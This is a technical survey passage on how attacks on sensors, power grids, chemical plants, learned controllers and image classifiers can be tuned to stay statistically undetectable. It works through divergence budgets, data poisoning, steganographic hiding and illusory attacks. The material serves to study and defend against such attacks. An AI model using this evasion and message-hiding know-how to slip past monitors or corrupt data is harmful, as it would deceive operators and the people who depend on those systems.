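An attacker who adds a fixed amount of divergence at every step will eventually be easy to detect, however small the amount. If a sensor takes ten readings a second and the attacker adds 0.01 nats to each, the last useful lower bound on the detector's error is close to zero after 20 seconds, or 200 readings. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that for any two different distributions, the lowest possible sum of errors falls exponentially with the number of independent observations. A fixed divergence per step therefore gives the attacker limited time, which may be long enough to cause a crash but too short to falsify a month of measurements.

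Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, make this objection to the definition that Bai and colleagues use, and propose a stricter one. Their definition requires that, however long a detector runs, its probability of catching the attack never exceeds its false-alarm probability by more than ε. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, this holds if the total divergence never exceeds ln(1/(1 − ε²)). For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.01 nats for the entire attack, which the sensor attacker above would use up on the first reading. Pinsker's inequality permits twice as much, 2ε² or 0.02 nats, which is still very little.

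An attack can continue indefinitely within a finite total divergence budget if the divergence at step t shrinks slightly faster than 1/t. The gain from a small attack is proportional to the square root of its divergence, so the gain per step shrinks only slightly faster than 1/√t, and the accumulated gain grows almost as fast as √t. In some control systems, a small initial disturbance also grows without further action by the attacker, as a later section on sensors explains.

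Both kinds of budget have to cover patterns across time as well as individual observations. Suppose a generator makes the car ahead brake hard in exactly 10% of encounters, as in real traffic, but produces encounters in identical pairs. Each encounter has zero divergence by itself, but each pair has a divergence of 0.325 nats from two independent encounters. Bai and colleagues derive the general rule for measurements that would normally be independent once the controller has subtracted its predictions. The total divergence is the sum of the individual divergences plus a term for how much each measurement reveals about the next. A test that examines inputs together can therefore catch an attacker who reuses a few realistic ones, even if each input passes by itself.

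### Hiding a few malicious items among many

The attacker can also mix malicious items into real data. Let A be the distribution of the malicious items and let ρ be their share of the data, so that

Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρA.

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is then 1 + ρ(A(x)/P(x) − 1), which is close to 1 when ρ is small. Writing the ratio as 1 + u, the divergence is the average over real data of (1 + u)·ln(1 + u), or approximately u + u²/2. The average of u is zero because P and A both add up to 1, and what remains is

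D(Q||P) ≈ ρ²·χ²/2, where χ² = Σ P(x)·(A(x)/P(x) − 1)².

The quantity χ² is the chi-squared divergence of A from P. It measures how unusual the malicious items are, with extra weight on those very rare in real data. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the approximation becomes exact as ρ approaches zero, provided χ² is finite. If one encounter in ten comes from the hard-braking generator and the rest are real, the divergence falls from 0.511 nats per encounter to 0.008.

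Over n independent items, the total divergence is about nρ²χ²/2. An attacker with a total budget of B nats can therefore include about

ρn ≈ √(2Bn/χ²)

malicious items. For the classifier with a 1% error rate, suppose every malicious item is one it gets wrong and these items otherwise look like its ordinary errors. Then χ² is 99. A budget of half a nat, which keeps any detector's errors at a sum of 0.50 or more, allows about ten malicious items among 10,000 and about 100 among a million. The number grows with the size of the dataset, but the share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

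If every malicious item belongs to a category that makes up one in a million real items, χ² is about a million. The attacker then needs roughly a million items to hide one malicious item, because a million real items would contain about one from that category.

The same limit applies to steganography, the practice of concealing a message in innocent-looking data, such as a photograph, so that nobody suspects it is there. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, Cachin treats the observer's problem as a choice between two distributions, one for innocent covers and one for covers with a message inside, and measures security by the KL divergence between them. Later papers differ in the direction they use. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) uses the divergence of innocent images from altered ones, which corresponds to D(P||Q) here, while *Provable Secure Steganography Based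 on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) uses the reverse.

When hiding isn't perfect, a sender of n images must keep the total message length proportional to √n to avoid nearly certain detection, as *Information Forensics and Security* explains. This is the square-root law of steganography. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates it with two covers, one with four times as many elements as the other. At the same risk of detection, the larger cover can hide only twice as many bits. Those bits alter half as large a share of its elements, which cuts the divergence per element to a quarter, so the total divergence is the same for both covers.

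*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the hidden message can grow as √n·log n or even in proportion to n. It attributes the largest differences to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. For example, the message can grow in proportion to n if the sender can embed it without changing the distribution, since each item then adds zero divergence.

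Uncertainty about P also helps the attacker. Suppose the defender knows only that the classifier's normal error rate is somewhere between 1.0% and 1.1%. If the true rate is 1.0%, an attacker can add 1,000 errors to a million inputs, ten times what the square-root calculation allowed, and the error rate stays within that range. Collecting more data during the attack won't help, because the defender doesn't know what the error rate would have been without it.

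### When a large divergence is hard to detect

The bounds show that attacks with a small divergence are hard to detect, but attacks with a large divergence can be hard to detect too. Suppose 0.1% of an attacker's items could never occur in real data and the other 99.9% follow P exactly. D(Q||P) is then infinite, so the bounds based on it don't rule out a perfect detector, even though 99.9% of the items can't be told apart from real data.

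The best test flags any record that contains an impossible item. Polyanskiy and Wu use this test to handle infinite divergence in their proof of the Chernoff–Stein lemma. The test never raises a false alarm, but it misses the attack until such an item appears. The probability of a miss after n items is 0.999^n, which is 90% after 100 items, 37% after 1,000, and 1% after about 4,600.

D(P||Q) describes this attack better, at 0.001 nats per item. After 100 items, Pinsker's inequality with D(P||Q) gives a minimum of 0.78 for the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, reasonably close to the true value of 0.90. If the strange items had a probability of one in a million in real data, D(Q||P) would be small too, but the difficulty of detecting the attack over 100 items would barely change.

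Limited computing power can also keep a detector from using a large divergence. A good pseudorandom generator can expand 128 secret random bits into 1,000 bits that no known practical test can tell from truly random ones. The output's KL divergence from true randomness is still at least 604 nats, because the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A detector with unlimited computing power could try every secret to see whether any of them produces a given string, but a real one can't. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a definition of security that relies on this limit, requiring only that no efficient algorithm can tell hidden messages from ordinary output with more than a negligible advantage.

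### Setting an adversary's budget by detection errors

The previous section subjected the attacker to a penalty of λ per nat of divergence but gave no way to choose λ. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent faced the same problem in their work on decisions that hold up when an economic model is wrong, where a fictitious adversary is similarly penalized for distorting the model. They set the penalty using a detection error probability. This is the probability that a likelihood ratio test picks the wrong model from a record as long as the available data, when the original and distorted models are equally likely to have produced it. It equals the average of the false-alarm and miss probabilities.

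The economist starts with a trial value of λ and finds the adversary's best distortion for that value. She then simulates many records from both models, counts how often the test picks the wrong model, and adjusts λ until the error probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10%. The available data would probably have exposed a distortion with a much lower error probability, so there is less need to guard against it. A distortion with a higher error probability could easily have gone unnoticed.

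For distortions that shift the mean of normally distributed data, a detection error probability of 10% corresponds to a total KL divergence of 3.3 nats. Spread over 50 years of quarterly data, this is 0.016 nats per quarter. With four times as much data and the same error probability, the adversary could use only a quarter of the divergence per observation and shift the mean half as far.

The same procedure could set λ for a generator of test scenarios, with the number of recorded drives in place of the length of the economic data. It is less useful for predicting what a real attacker will do. An attacker who needs to succeed only once, before anyone can respond, may not care how easy the attack is to detect afterwards.

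## Sensor attacks where the trade-off can be calculated exactly

The operator of a power grid cannot observe its whole state directly. Sensors measure the power flowing at various points, with some random error, and a computer uses their readings to estimate the state. The operator relies on this estimate to run the grid. An attacker who gets into the communication network can spoil the estimate by adding something to the readings. If the state and the sensor errors both follow normal distributions, there are formulas for both the attack's strength and its realism.

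In an example with one sensor, the state varies around its average with a variance of 10 and the sensor adds an error with a variance of 1, so the readings have a variance of 11. The best estimate of the state's deviation from its average is 10/11 of the reading's deviation, with a mean squared error of 0.91.

The simplest attack adds the same number m to every reading. Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun (2021) analyse such attacks in *Data-Injection Attacks*, assuming that the operator knows which offset to look for but not whether it is there. The offset shifts the distribution of readings without changing its shape, and the divergence D is m²/22 nats per reading. This gives m = √(22D), which is the square-root law from the general frontier, and here the law is exact for offsets of any size. An offset of 1 moves the estimate by 0.91 and has a divergence of 0.045 nats per reading.

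An offset suits an attacker who wants the estimate to be too high, but random noise works better for one who only wants it to be wrong. Noise with a variance of 1 adds about 0.83 to the mean squared error, the same as an offset of 1, but its divergence is only 0.0019 nats, less than a twentieth of the offset's. The divergence is smaller because the noise only slightly widens the existing spread of the readings, while the offset shifts them all in the same direction.

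### Noise that removes information

Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2018), in *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid*, measure attack strength by the information the operator loses. The mutual information between the state and the readings is the average amount, in nats, by which the readings reduce the operator's uncertainty about the state. It is zero when the two are unrelated. For one sensor it equals ½ ln(1 + signal variance/noise variance), which is 1.20 nats in the example. The attacker chooses the noise that minimises

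I(state; readings) + λ·D(Q||P),

where P is the distribution of normal readings, Q is the distribution of attacked ones, and λ is again the price of divergence. At λ = 1, this sum is itself a KL divergence. It measures how far the attack falls short of an ideal one, in which the readings keep their usual distribution but have nothing to do with the state. The attacker can't reach that ideal here, because noise that is independent of the state always makes the readings more spread out.

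Making the attack independent of the grid's state restricts the attacker, but it also makes the attack easier because the attacker doesn't need to know the current state. The attacker does need to know the grid's layout, the electrical properties of its lines, its operating point, and the variances and correlations of the state. Esnaola and colleagues point out that the attacker can estimate these variances and correlations from historical data, and that the resulting attack approaches the intended one as the amount of data grows. The calculation also assumes that readings depend linearly on the state. The attack noise is Gaussian because, for a given covariance, Gaussian noise leaves the operator with the least information.

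According to Sun and colleagues, when λ ≥ 1, the attack noise should have the covariance of the real signal in the readings, divided by λ. If the readings from two sensors normally rise and fall together, the noise added to them does too. For a single sensor with a signal variance of 10, the noise has a variance of 10/λ.

This formula is correct at λ = 1 but not above it. Write S for the signal variance, N for the sensor's own noise and a for the attack noise. Setting the derivative of the one-sensor objective to zero gives

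a(a + N) = S(S + N)/λ,

so the best attack at λ = 2 has a variance of 6.9 instead of 5, and at λ = 10 it has 2.9 instead of 1. The published attack is more cautious than its stated λ calls for. With one sensor the mistake only mislabels the attacks, because more noise always removes more information and adds more divergence, so no other independent Gaussian attack does more harm at the same divergence. With several sensors, the published formula also divides the noise between them in slightly the wrong proportions.

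| Attack noise variance | λ in the published formula | λ for which this noise is optimal | Operator's information, nats | Divergence, nats per reading | Mean squared error if the operator is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no attack | no attack | 1.20 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 0.90 | 0.0019 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.7 | 0.49 | 0.040 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.131 | 9.2 |

The divergences are calculated as ½(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the variance of attacked readings divided by the variance of normal ones. In the last row, an operator unaware of the attack has a mean squared error of 9.2, hardly better than the 10 they would get by ignoring the sensor and always guessing the average.

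The attack with a variance of 1, which the published formula gives for λ = 10, removes 0.30 nats of information, while the strongest attack removes 0.88. The weaker attack does about a third of the harm with 1.5% of the divergence. If successive readings were independent, it could run 67 times as long before reaching the same total divergence.

Precise sensors are the easiest to attack in this way. For small attacks, the information lost is about (S/N)·√D, so it grows with the ratio of signal to noise. If the signal variance in the example rises from 10 to 100, attack noise with a variance of 1 removes 0.34 nats of information at a divergence of only 0.00002. The attack doubles the sensor's error variance, but nearly all the spread in the readings comes from real changes in the state, so the extra error is hard to notice.

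Sun and colleagues justify their use of D(Q||P) with the Chernoff–Stein lemma, but for an operator who caps false alarms, the correct divergence under the lemma is D(P||Q). For the strongest attack in the table, D(P||Q) is 0.085 nats and D(Q||P) is 0.131, while for the weakest attack the two are almost equal.

### Simulated power grids

Sun and colleagues simulated their attack on standard test grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and consumers connect. The simulated operator used a likelihood ratio test on one set of readings at a time and flagged any set that was at least twice as likely under the attack as in normal operation.

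In earlier simulations with λ = 1, attacks were detected too often to be practical, so the weight λ was added to the objective. As λ rose, the detection probability first fell roughly in proportion to log λ, and the theory predicts an exponential fall at large λ. The operator's information returned to normal more slowly, so an attack could still do some damage after the test had almost stopped detecting it. The square-root law predicts the same pattern, since for faint noise the damage shrinks in proportion to the noise variance and the divergence in proportion to the square of the variance.

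Part of the fall in detection comes from the fixed threshold. In the one-sensor example, the same rule flags 13% of readings under the strongest attack and 4% of normal readings. Under the weakest attack in the table, it flags almost nothing, about six in 100,000 attacked readings and three in 100,000 normal ones. An operator who adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms at 4% would flag about 5% of the attacked readings. That difference is nearly useless for judging a single reading, but it would add up over many.

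An attacker would like to know in advance which λ gives a chosen detection probability. This is hard to calculate because the test depends on a weighted sum of squared normal variables, whose distribution has no simple formula. Sun and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on the detection probability. The bound is loose: the inequality used to derive it alone introduces a gap of more than a factor of ten. Attackers who relied on it would choose a much larger λ than necessary and do less damage than they could. The bound is tighter when the sensors are noisier.

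Strong correlations between different parts of the grid let the attacker remove more information with less risk of detection, especially on the 118-bus grid. Weak and moderate correlations made little difference. Sun and colleagues also gave the attacker a slightly wrong operating point. The attack then removed less information, but the detection probability changed little and sometimes fell. Keeping the grid's operating point secret may therefore limit the damage without making the attack easier to detect.

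### Systems that change over time

So far, each set of readings has been independent of the others. In a system with memory, such as a vehicle or a chemical plant, the operator can predict the next reading from earlier ones and from the commands sent to the machine. The Kalman filter is a standard way to do this. It predicts each reading, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimate of the system's state. In normal operation, the prediction errors are independent and all have the same normal distribution, which the operator can easily test for.

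The ε-stealthy attacks of Bai and colleagues replace the commands instead of the readings, and their KL divergence is limited to a long-run average of ε nats per step. An attacker can reach this limit by making the prediction errors too large or correlated over time. A correlation of 0.5 between successive errors adds 0.14 nats per step, even though each error looks normal by itself.

The best attack keeps the prediction errors uncorrelated and uses the whole budget to make them larger. The machine's dynamics spread the effect of each false command over many later readings, so the attacker starts with the independent noise that should appear in the prediction errors and calculates backwards which commands would produce it. This is possible if the system is right-invertible, meaning that commands can produce any desired pattern in the readings. For an example system with two commands and three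 readings, which lacks this property, Bai and colleagues designed a heuristic attack that came fairly close to the theoretical maximum.

For a system with one reading, the maximum comes from the same equation as the one-sensor table, r − 1 − ln r = 2ε, where r is the factor by which the variance of the prediction errors grows. A budget of 0.0001 nats per step lets the attacker increase the variance by 2%, 0.01 nats by 21%, and one nat by 350%. For small budgets the increase is about 2√ε, and for large ones it grows in proportion to ε. To achieve the maximum, the attacker has to know the system's parameters and the controller's intended commands, but gains nothing from also knowing the state.

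At ε = 0 the attacker can do no damage. This result depends on Bai and colleagues defining damage as the error in the predicted readings and excluding systems in which some commands can change the state without affecting the readings.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, ask how an attacker should distribute a disturbance between slow and fast fluctuations. The attacker adds a signal to the input of a simple stable system, hoping to disturb its state as much as possible while changing its output as little as possible. Let S(ω) be the normal power of the output at frequency ω, meaning how much of its variance comes from fluctuations at that frequency. The best attack adds output power of

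ζS(ω)² / (1 − ζS(ω)),

where the attacker raises the constant ζ until the distortion reaches its target or the divergence reaches its limit. When the output has equal power at every frequency, the trade-off reduces to the one-sensor equation again.

An attack is easiest to hide where the system already fluctuates most. For small attacks, the optimal added power in each frequency range is proportional to the square of the normal power there. If slow fluctuations normally have four times as much power as fast ones, the attack should add 16 times as much power to the slow ones. Splitting the added power evenly between the two ranges would produce about 4.5 times the divergence for the same distortion.

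Fang and Zhu note that the attacker can find this signal using only the output's power spectrum and the way the system responds to inputs, without knowing the system's internal workings. Anyone with recordings of the output can estimate the spectrum, and engineers routinely estimate the response from data.

The assumption of stability matters because a disturbance in a stable system fades unless the attacker keeps renewing it. In an unstable system, such as a drone that would tip over without constant correction, a small deviation grows by itself. Suppose deviations grow by 10% per step, and the attacker introduces a false deviation of 0.01 into the readings and makes it grow at the same rate. The controller then acts on a false estimate of the machine's state, and the true state drifts from that estimate by 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. The falsified readings look like those of a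 machine that had a small disturbance at the start and recovered from it. The total divergence stays finite however long the attack lasts, at least until the machine leaves the range in which the linear model holds.

### Attackers who do not share their noise

The published attack on power grids needs one attacker with access to every sensor, because the noise on different sensors has to be correlated. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) models a separate attacker for each sensor, who adds noise independent of the other attackers' noise and chooses only its variance.

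Attackers who don't coordinate are far easier to detect when two sensors measure the same quantity. Suppose both sensors are like the one in the table, and two attackers add independent noise with a variance of 1, one to each sensor. The divergence is only 0.0019 nats for each sensor alone but 0.154 nats for the two together, because the attack doubles the variance of the difference between the readings, which normally contains only sensor error. A single attacker who added identical noise to both sensors would have a joint divergence of only 0.0021 nats and would remove more information, 0.50 nats instead of 0.32. Operators therefore have good reason to install overlapping sensors and test them jointly, though this does little against a coordinated attack.

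Ye and colleagues treat the attackers' choices as a game, in three versions. In the first, every attacker cares about the operator's total information and about a detector that examines all the readings together. In the second, each attacker cares about the information from only one sensor, but still about the joint detector. In the third, the attackers care about total information but expect the operator to check each sensor separately. For λ ≥ 1, Ye and colleagues find that each version has exactly one equilibrium, a set of noise levels at which no attacker would want to change only its own. The attackers can find it by taking turns adjusting their noise levels in response to the others' current levels.

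On a simulated grid with nine buses, each attacker started with a noise level that made sense given what the others had done so far, but by the end of the first round the total divergence was too high. The attackers reduced their noise in the second round, and the operator recovered some information. When the attackers cared only about their own sensors, the first round left them worse off by their own measure than if nobody had attacked.

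These "decentralised" attackers are only partly independent. They don't have to coordinate their random numbers, but they all know the full model of the grid and can observe one another's noise levels while they take turns. Real attackers who lacked both the model and these observations might never get past the overshoot, which would help the operator.

### Finding the most vulnerable sensors

Operators can use the same calculations to decide which sensors to protect first. In one version of the game, the operator's information dropped sharply when the attackers reached the sensors measuring power injected at a bus. Ye and colleagues connect this with earlier work that found those sensors more vulnerable than those measuring flow along a line.

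In *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, Ye and Tang (2025) use this idea to rank attacks on chemical plants. False readings do more harm in a plant with feedback, because the controller acts on them and disturbs the process. Ye and Tang measure attack strength by a second KL divergence, between the attacked and normal joint distributions of the plant's true state and the operator's estimate. The attacker tries to make this divergence large while keeping the divergence of the readings small. Ye and Tang calculate the best attack on each sensor, compare the attacks by disruption and risk of detection, and extend the attack to several sensors by adding the best remaining one at each step. The same comparison works for whole units of a plant.

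When the attack variance is large, both divergences grow in proportion to it. The attacker's best choice is therefore unlimited noise if the weight λ is below a threshold that differs between sensors, and no attack if λ is too high.

Ye and Tang tested attacks on single sensors in a simulated plant with two connected reactors. Between λ = 6 and λ = 7, both the disruption of the operator's estimates and the detection probability fell sharply. Above about λ = 11, the disruption barely changed, while the detection probability continued to fall. At λ = 8, an attack on the first sensor alone visibly changed the distributions of temperature and concentration in both reactors.

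The detection figures probably make the attacks look harder to detect than they are. Ye and Tang's formula for the attacked readings adds the attacker's noise to the plant's normal variation, but the attack also makes the plant vary more, which the sensors pick up. Their detector also examines one moment at a time, so it ignores unusual patterns over time. An operator could still use the ranking to choose which sensors to examine first, but should recalculate the risk of detection with the disturbed plant in the model before relying on that risk figure.

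## Strong attacks that look statistically ordinary

The noise attacks on power grids change the distribution of the readings because independent noise makes them more spread out. An attacker who can see and replace each reading can do more damage without changing the distribution. In the earlier single-sensor example, the readings follow a normal distribution with a variance of 11. If the attacker reflects every reading about the average, so that 3 above becomes 3 below, the false readings have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, because a normal distribution is symmetric. The KL divergence is therefore zero, but the operator's mean squared error rises from 0.91 to 37.3, about four times the error under the strongest noise attack in that example.

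This is consistent with the strength–divergence frontier, which assumes that the attacker's gain depends only on the data that P describes. Here the gain depends on how each reading relates to the true state, which the operator never sees.

Let P(s, o) and Q(s, o) be the joint distributions of the state s and the observation o in normal operation and under attack. A defender who sees only o can use only the divergence between the two distributions of o. Discarding s is a form of data processing, which cannot increase KL divergence, so the defender's divergence is at most the divergence between P and Q. It can be zero even when the divergence between P and Q is infinite. The attacker can therefore pair states with the wrong observations without increasing the defender's divergence, as long as each observation appears as often as usual. A second sensor that the attacker couldn't reach would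 quickly expose an attack that reflects the first sensor's readings, because the two sensors would move in opposite directions.

### A two-state example

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) give a small example in *Illusory Attacks*. A victim starts each round in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3. It observes the state and picks one of two actions, only one of which is right for that state. The average rewards they report are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the victim earns an average of 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 per round.

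An attacker who ignores detection always shows the victim the wrong state, and the victim earns nothing. But state 1 then appears in two thirds of rounds instead of one third, which gives a KL divergence of (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 nats per round, in either direction.

A careful attacker shows state 2 whenever the true state is 1, and shows state 1 in half the rounds when the true state is 2. The victim then sees state 1 in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of rounds, the same share as without an attack. It acts correctly only in the third of rounds when the true state is 2 and the attacker leaves the observation alone, so it earns 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 per round on average. The attacker can therefore do five sixths of the possible harm with zero KL divergence, but doing the remaining sixth raises the divergence to 0.23 nats per round.

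An undetectable attacker can do more harm when the situation is less predictable. With two states, it can mislead the victim in at most a fraction 2p of rounds, where p is the probability of the rarer state. That is two thirds of rounds here, but only 2% if the rarer state comes up 1% of the time. If the victim always starts in the same state, the attacker can't mislead it without showing it something that never normally happens.

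The attack also depends on the victim not seeing its rewards. In normal operation, a victim that always takes the right action for what it sees never earns zero. Under attack, it earns zero in two thirds of rounds, so a victim that saw its rewards would detect the attack at the first zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim has no independent record of its rewards while operating. They argue that rewards are often sparse or delayed, and that a victim that infers its reward from its observations will get it wrong when the observations are false.

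### Illusory attacks

A robot or vehicle acts many times in a row, so a detector can check each observation against earlier ones and against the actions taken in between. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore apply the divergence limit to complete histories of observations and actions. If P is the distribution of these histories without an attack and Q is their distribution under attack, an ε-illusory attack is the one that minimises the victim's expected total reward subject to

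D(P||Q) ≤ ε.

A perfect illusory attack alters the victim's observations but has a divergence of zero, so no test of the victim's history can detect it, however much data the victim collects.

The limit is on D(P||Q), the reverse of the divergence in the frontier calculations. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose this direction to match Cachin's work on steganography. The limit restricts how quickly a detector's misses can become rarer, but it allows occasional observations that would be impossible without an attack, which make D(Q||P) infinite. For perfect illusory attacks, both divergences are zero, so the direction doesn't matter. Since ε limits each run separately, an attack that reaches the limit every time eventually becomes detectable.

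### Tests on simulated control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested illusory attacks on programs that balance a pole on a cart, hold a pendulum upright, or make one of two simulated robots run. They trained each program without an attacker and then froze it.

The perfect illusory attack starts by reflecting the first observation, as the reflected sensor does. This leaves the observation's distribution unchanged because the random starting positions in these tasks are symmetric about a central point. Reflecting later observations would reveal the attack, because the victim would see the cart move left when it pushed the cart right. Instead, the attacker starts a second simulation from the reflected position and shows the victim the effects of its actions there, so the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls.

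They also trained an adversary, rewarding it for harming the victim and penalising it for showing the victim changes that the task's dynamics would not produce. For comparison, they ran two conventional attacks that limit only the size of the change to each observation. One searches for a small misleading change and works only in the pole task, while the other trains an adversary to minimise the victim's reward.

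The detector was a small neural network that predicted each observation from the previous one and the victim's action. It flagged a run if any observation was too far from the prediction, with the threshold set to flag 3% of normal runs. The scores below are averages across the tasks, on a scale from 0 for no harm to 100 for the most harmful attack. Smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to the victim's observations.

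| Attack | Harm score, no defence | Harm score with smoothing | How often the detector flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small misleading change (pole task only) | 97 | 97 | almost always |
| Trained adversary, limited change | 87 | 62 | almost always |
| Trained illusory adversary | 67 | 59 | rarely |
| Perfect illusory attack | 57 | 53 | excluded as undetectable |

Franzmeyer and colleagues then multiplied each score by the probability of escaping detection, which assumes that a flagged run does no harm. The conventional attacks fell to nearly zero, and the trained illusory adversary scored highest. The assumption is generous to the defender, since a flag helps only if there is a safe fallback and enough time to use it. But the illusory attacks would still score higher if a flag prevented only half the harm, because the conventional trained adversary would drop from 87 to about 44, below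 both of them.

The perfect attack scored lowest partly because nobody optimised it for harm. It hides the real state from the victim, and any harm that follows is a matter of chance. It did little damage in the task with the one-legged robot, and Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

The trained adversary's low detection rate is limited evidence that it is hard to detect, because its training penalised implausible changes from one observation to the next and the detector checked almost the same thing. A test over longer stretches might catch it more often. The perfect attack doesn't have this weakness in these simulators, but it relies on their simplicity. In all four tasks the next state follows exactly from the current state and the action, and the attacker ran the simulator's own code. Someone attacking a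 physical robot would have only an approximate model of it, and every error in that model would add divergence.

In one experiment, the attacker couldn't change part of the victim's observation. In the pole task, victims trained against an attacker learned to use this protected part, and a true view of the pole helped them more than a true view of the cart. This fits the theory that the protected part helps more when it reveals more about the state the attacker wants to hide.

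### A test with ten people

Ten people with graduate-level education watched a normal video of the pole and the pendulum, then judged whether short clips showed the same system. They marked more than 80% of clips under conventional attacks as suspicious. They marked only 32.4% of clips under the trained illusory attack, about the same as the one third of normal clips they marked. Their false alarm and miss rates for illusory attacks therefore add up to about 1, as they would for a detector that ignores the data.

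The sample is too small to show that people can't tell illusory clips from normal ones. Ten participants each judged 12 clips of each kind, giving 120 judgements per kind. The margin of error on the difference between the two kinds is about 12 percentage points, and probably more because the same ten people made all the judgements. The pole clips were also only ten frames long. Someone who had operated the system for months and could watch it for an hour might do much better.

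### Work since 2022

Franzmeyer and colleagues circulated their work on illusory attacks in 2022 and presented the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported attacks on a learned controller in a power system. When the attacker kept the changes small enough, a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance calculated from pairwise similarities between samples, did not distinguish the altered observations from the originals. The same test, applied to the differences between successive observations, did not rule out detection. Keeping the changes this small also reduced the harm. The attack matched the observations taken one at a time, whereas an illusory attack has to match the whole sequence.

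*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) moves the attack to the training stage. Before the victim starts learning, the attacker picks a random relabelling of the states and applies it throughout, so the victim learns the rules of the relabelled environment. With ten states, there are about 3.6 million relabellings. The victim has never seen the original environment, so it has no samples from P to compare with its observations and can't run the tests described so far. An outsider with clean records of the same environment might still notice the attack.

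The idea has also become a standard baseline attack. *CIVA* (2026) uses a version of it on agents that act on camera images and predict how the scene will change. The attacker's reward decreases with the visual difference between the altered frame and a predicted clean frame. This keeps each frame plausible but does not limit KL divergence, which can be large over a sequence even when every frame looks right.

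### Staying close to a concept instead of an image

Illusory attacks exploit what the defender can't observe. An attacker can also exploit the choice of reference, the distribution used to judge realism. Most attacks on image classifiers have to stay close to a single picture. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the result still show the same object, such as a particular long-eared corgi, in any pose and against any background.

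They draw adversarial images from a product of two distributions:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_dis(x) · p_vic(x), with p_vic(x) ∝ p(target | x)^c.

Here p(target | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label the attacker wants, and c sets how much weight this probability gets. The other factor, p_dis, determines which images are acceptable. In a conventional attack, p_dis falls off with distance from the original picture. In the concept-based attack, it is a diffusion model trained on about 30 varied pictures of the object, most of them made with another image generator.

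The formula is exponential tilting with p_dis in place of the real distribution. Raising the classifier's probability to the power c is the same as multiplying by exp(c · log p(target | x)), so the attacker's gain is log p(target | x) and the penalty coefficient on divergence, λ, is 1/c. The experiments used c = 30, so doubling the classifier's probability for the target class multiplies an image's weight by about a billion.

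Zhang and colleagues tried to make ResNet-50, a standard classifier with 1,000 classes, assign each of 30 wrong labels to pictures of 26 objects. They generated ten candidates for each pairing of object and label and kept the best. The concept-based attack succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the same method built around a single image. With one candidate per pairing, the rates were 81.4% and 26.0%. Five annotators judged that 97% of the concept-based images and 80% of the single-image ones still showed the same object.

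The attack needs full access to the classifier to reach these rates. When Zhang and colleagues tested the images on other classifiers, the wrong label ranked first in fewer than 3% of cases. It ranked in the top five in only 4% to 12%, even under a selection rule that favoured the most convincing candidates.

### How they compare the divergences

To explain the higher success rate, Zhang and colleagues estimate how far p_dis is from p_vic, the distribution that favours images the classifier assigns to the target class. They calculate D(p_dis||p_vic) for the concept and subtract the same divergence for the single image. Both divergences contain the unknown normalising constant of p_vic, which cancels in the subtraction, so they can estimate the difference from samples. The average difference was negative for all 26 objects, ranging from −219 to −12,402, so the concept distribution was closer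 to p_vic. For some objects, though, the variation between target classes was larger than the average difference.

They also prove that widening p_dis reduces the reverse divergence, D(p_vic||p_dis), if images from p_vic lie further from the centre of the concept, on average, than images from p_dis do.

Part of the measured reduction may come from widening p_dis. D(p_dis||p_vic) includes the average of log p_dis(x), which is lower when p_dis is spread over many images than when it is concentrated on near-copies of a single picture, so widening it can reduce the divergence even if the classifier is no easier to fool. Neither divergence measures how easy the attack is to detect, which depends on the images the defender normally receives.

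### A different reference or a weaker trade-off?

Suppose a classifier mislabels one in a million near-copies of a photograph of a dog, but one in a thousand varied pictures of the same dog. An attack that always causes the error must then diverge by 13.8 nats from the distribution of near-copies, but by only 6.9 nats from the distribution of varied pictures. The second figure is lower because a new pose or background no longer counts as a departure from the reference distribution. With either reference, a higher error rate still requires more divergence, so the trade-off remains.

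The trade-off between strength and realism also appears within the experiment. When several candidates ranked the target class equally high, Zhang and colleagues tried choosing the one with the lowest classifier confidence and the one with the highest. Choosing the highest-confidence candidates raised the top-five rate on a second classifier from 2.8% to 8.7%, but lowered the share of images that annotators accepted as the same item from 97% to 88%.

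Whether the wider reference helps a real attacker depends on what the defender expects. Zhang and colleagues describe a seller who advertises a banned item on a second-hand platform and wants buyers, but not the automatic filter, to recognise it. The platform has no original photograph to compare with, so the seller can change the pose or background without raising the risk of detection. A system that held the original would measure a large difference between it and the new picture. The choice of reference also matters for text, since a harmful prompt in fluent English may be ordinary as language but unusual as a request.

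The concept distribution also differs from the platform's real distribution. Sellers mostly upload photographs, while these images come from a generator and may carry traces of it. Zhang and colleagues recommend detectors of AI-generated images as a defence. An attack can therefore stay close to its concept and still be far from P.

### Blind spots in robust training

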